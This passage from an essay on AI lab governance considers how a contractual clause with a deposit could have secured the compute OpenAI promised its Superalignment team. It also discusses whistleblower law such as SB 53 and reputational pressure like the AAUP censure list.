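The deposit makes the clause much easier to enforce. Without it, the researchers would have to sue their own employer, perhaps for years. American courts also tend to reject contractual penalties that far exceed a reasonable estimate of the loss, so a clause that relied only on the threat of an enormous fine against OpenAI might have failed.

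On the earlier estimates, each deposit would have been about $250 million, while the same chips could have brought in about $400 million a year in revenue. OpenAI might therefore still have preferred to keep the chips and lose the deposit. The researchers could then have bought compute from another supplier, but they would have lost access to OpenAI's newest models, so the trustee would also need the right to sue.

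| What went wrong | Would the clause have prevented it? |
|---|---|
| Nobody could say how to calculate the 20% | Yes. Schedule A fixes the amount and the first clause fixes the timing |
| The team reportedly received 1% to 2% of OpenAI's compute, mostly on its worst chips | Largely. The first audit would have exposed the shortfall by the end of January 2024 |
| Executives refused requests for extra compute | Only until the team had its 20% |
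| Altman later counted safety work across the whole company | Yes. The second clause excludes work on current products |
| OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024 | No, but it would have owed the compute until September 2027 |
| Sutskever lost his role and Jan Leike resigned | No |
| By 2025 the promised compute was only about 2% of OpenAI's total | No. A fixed amount shrinks as a share of a growing total |

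The clause would also have left OpenAI's managers free to refuse to hire for the programme or to make its papers wait for approval. A disagreement over what counts as research on future systems could have gone to the trustee, who might have known less about AI than either side.

OpenAI might well have refused to sign. If the commitment was never realistic, a finance department asked to deposit $250 million would probably have said so in 2023, and the researchers would have learned this before they joined. They might have settled for a quarter of the amount, or about 10 megawatts, which is more than the 2 to 4 megawatts they would have received if the reported 1% to 2% referred to OpenAI's 2023 compute.

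### Why formal rules still need pressure from staff

A company has little reason to sign such a clause unless it would lose something by refusing. As with informal concessions, candidates with other offers are in the best position to ask for one. After a candidate joins, executives can more easily offer a policy instead, which they can later rewrite.

Laws also need political support. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month, even though Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had just attracted enormous attention. The "Right to Warn" signers were far less famous, but they asked for specific rights that lawmakers could write into a bill. They still waited almost sixteen months for SB 53, which is longer than the Superalignment team existed.

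LawAI describes SB 53's whistleblower provisions as a way to enforce the rest of the law, and warns that California's agencies still need specialists who can assess employees' reports. The attorney general cannot act on a company's false statement about safety if nobody inside the company reports it. A researcher who reports one will still have to work with the same managers, and may depend on colleagues to notice if those managers retaliate.

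For decades, the American Association of University Professors has investigated universities that violate academic freedom or tenure and published a list of those it censures. The list has no legal force, but it embarrasses universities and warns academics who might apply for jobs there. Even tenure, one of the strongest formal protections a researcher can have, therefore relies partly on reputation.
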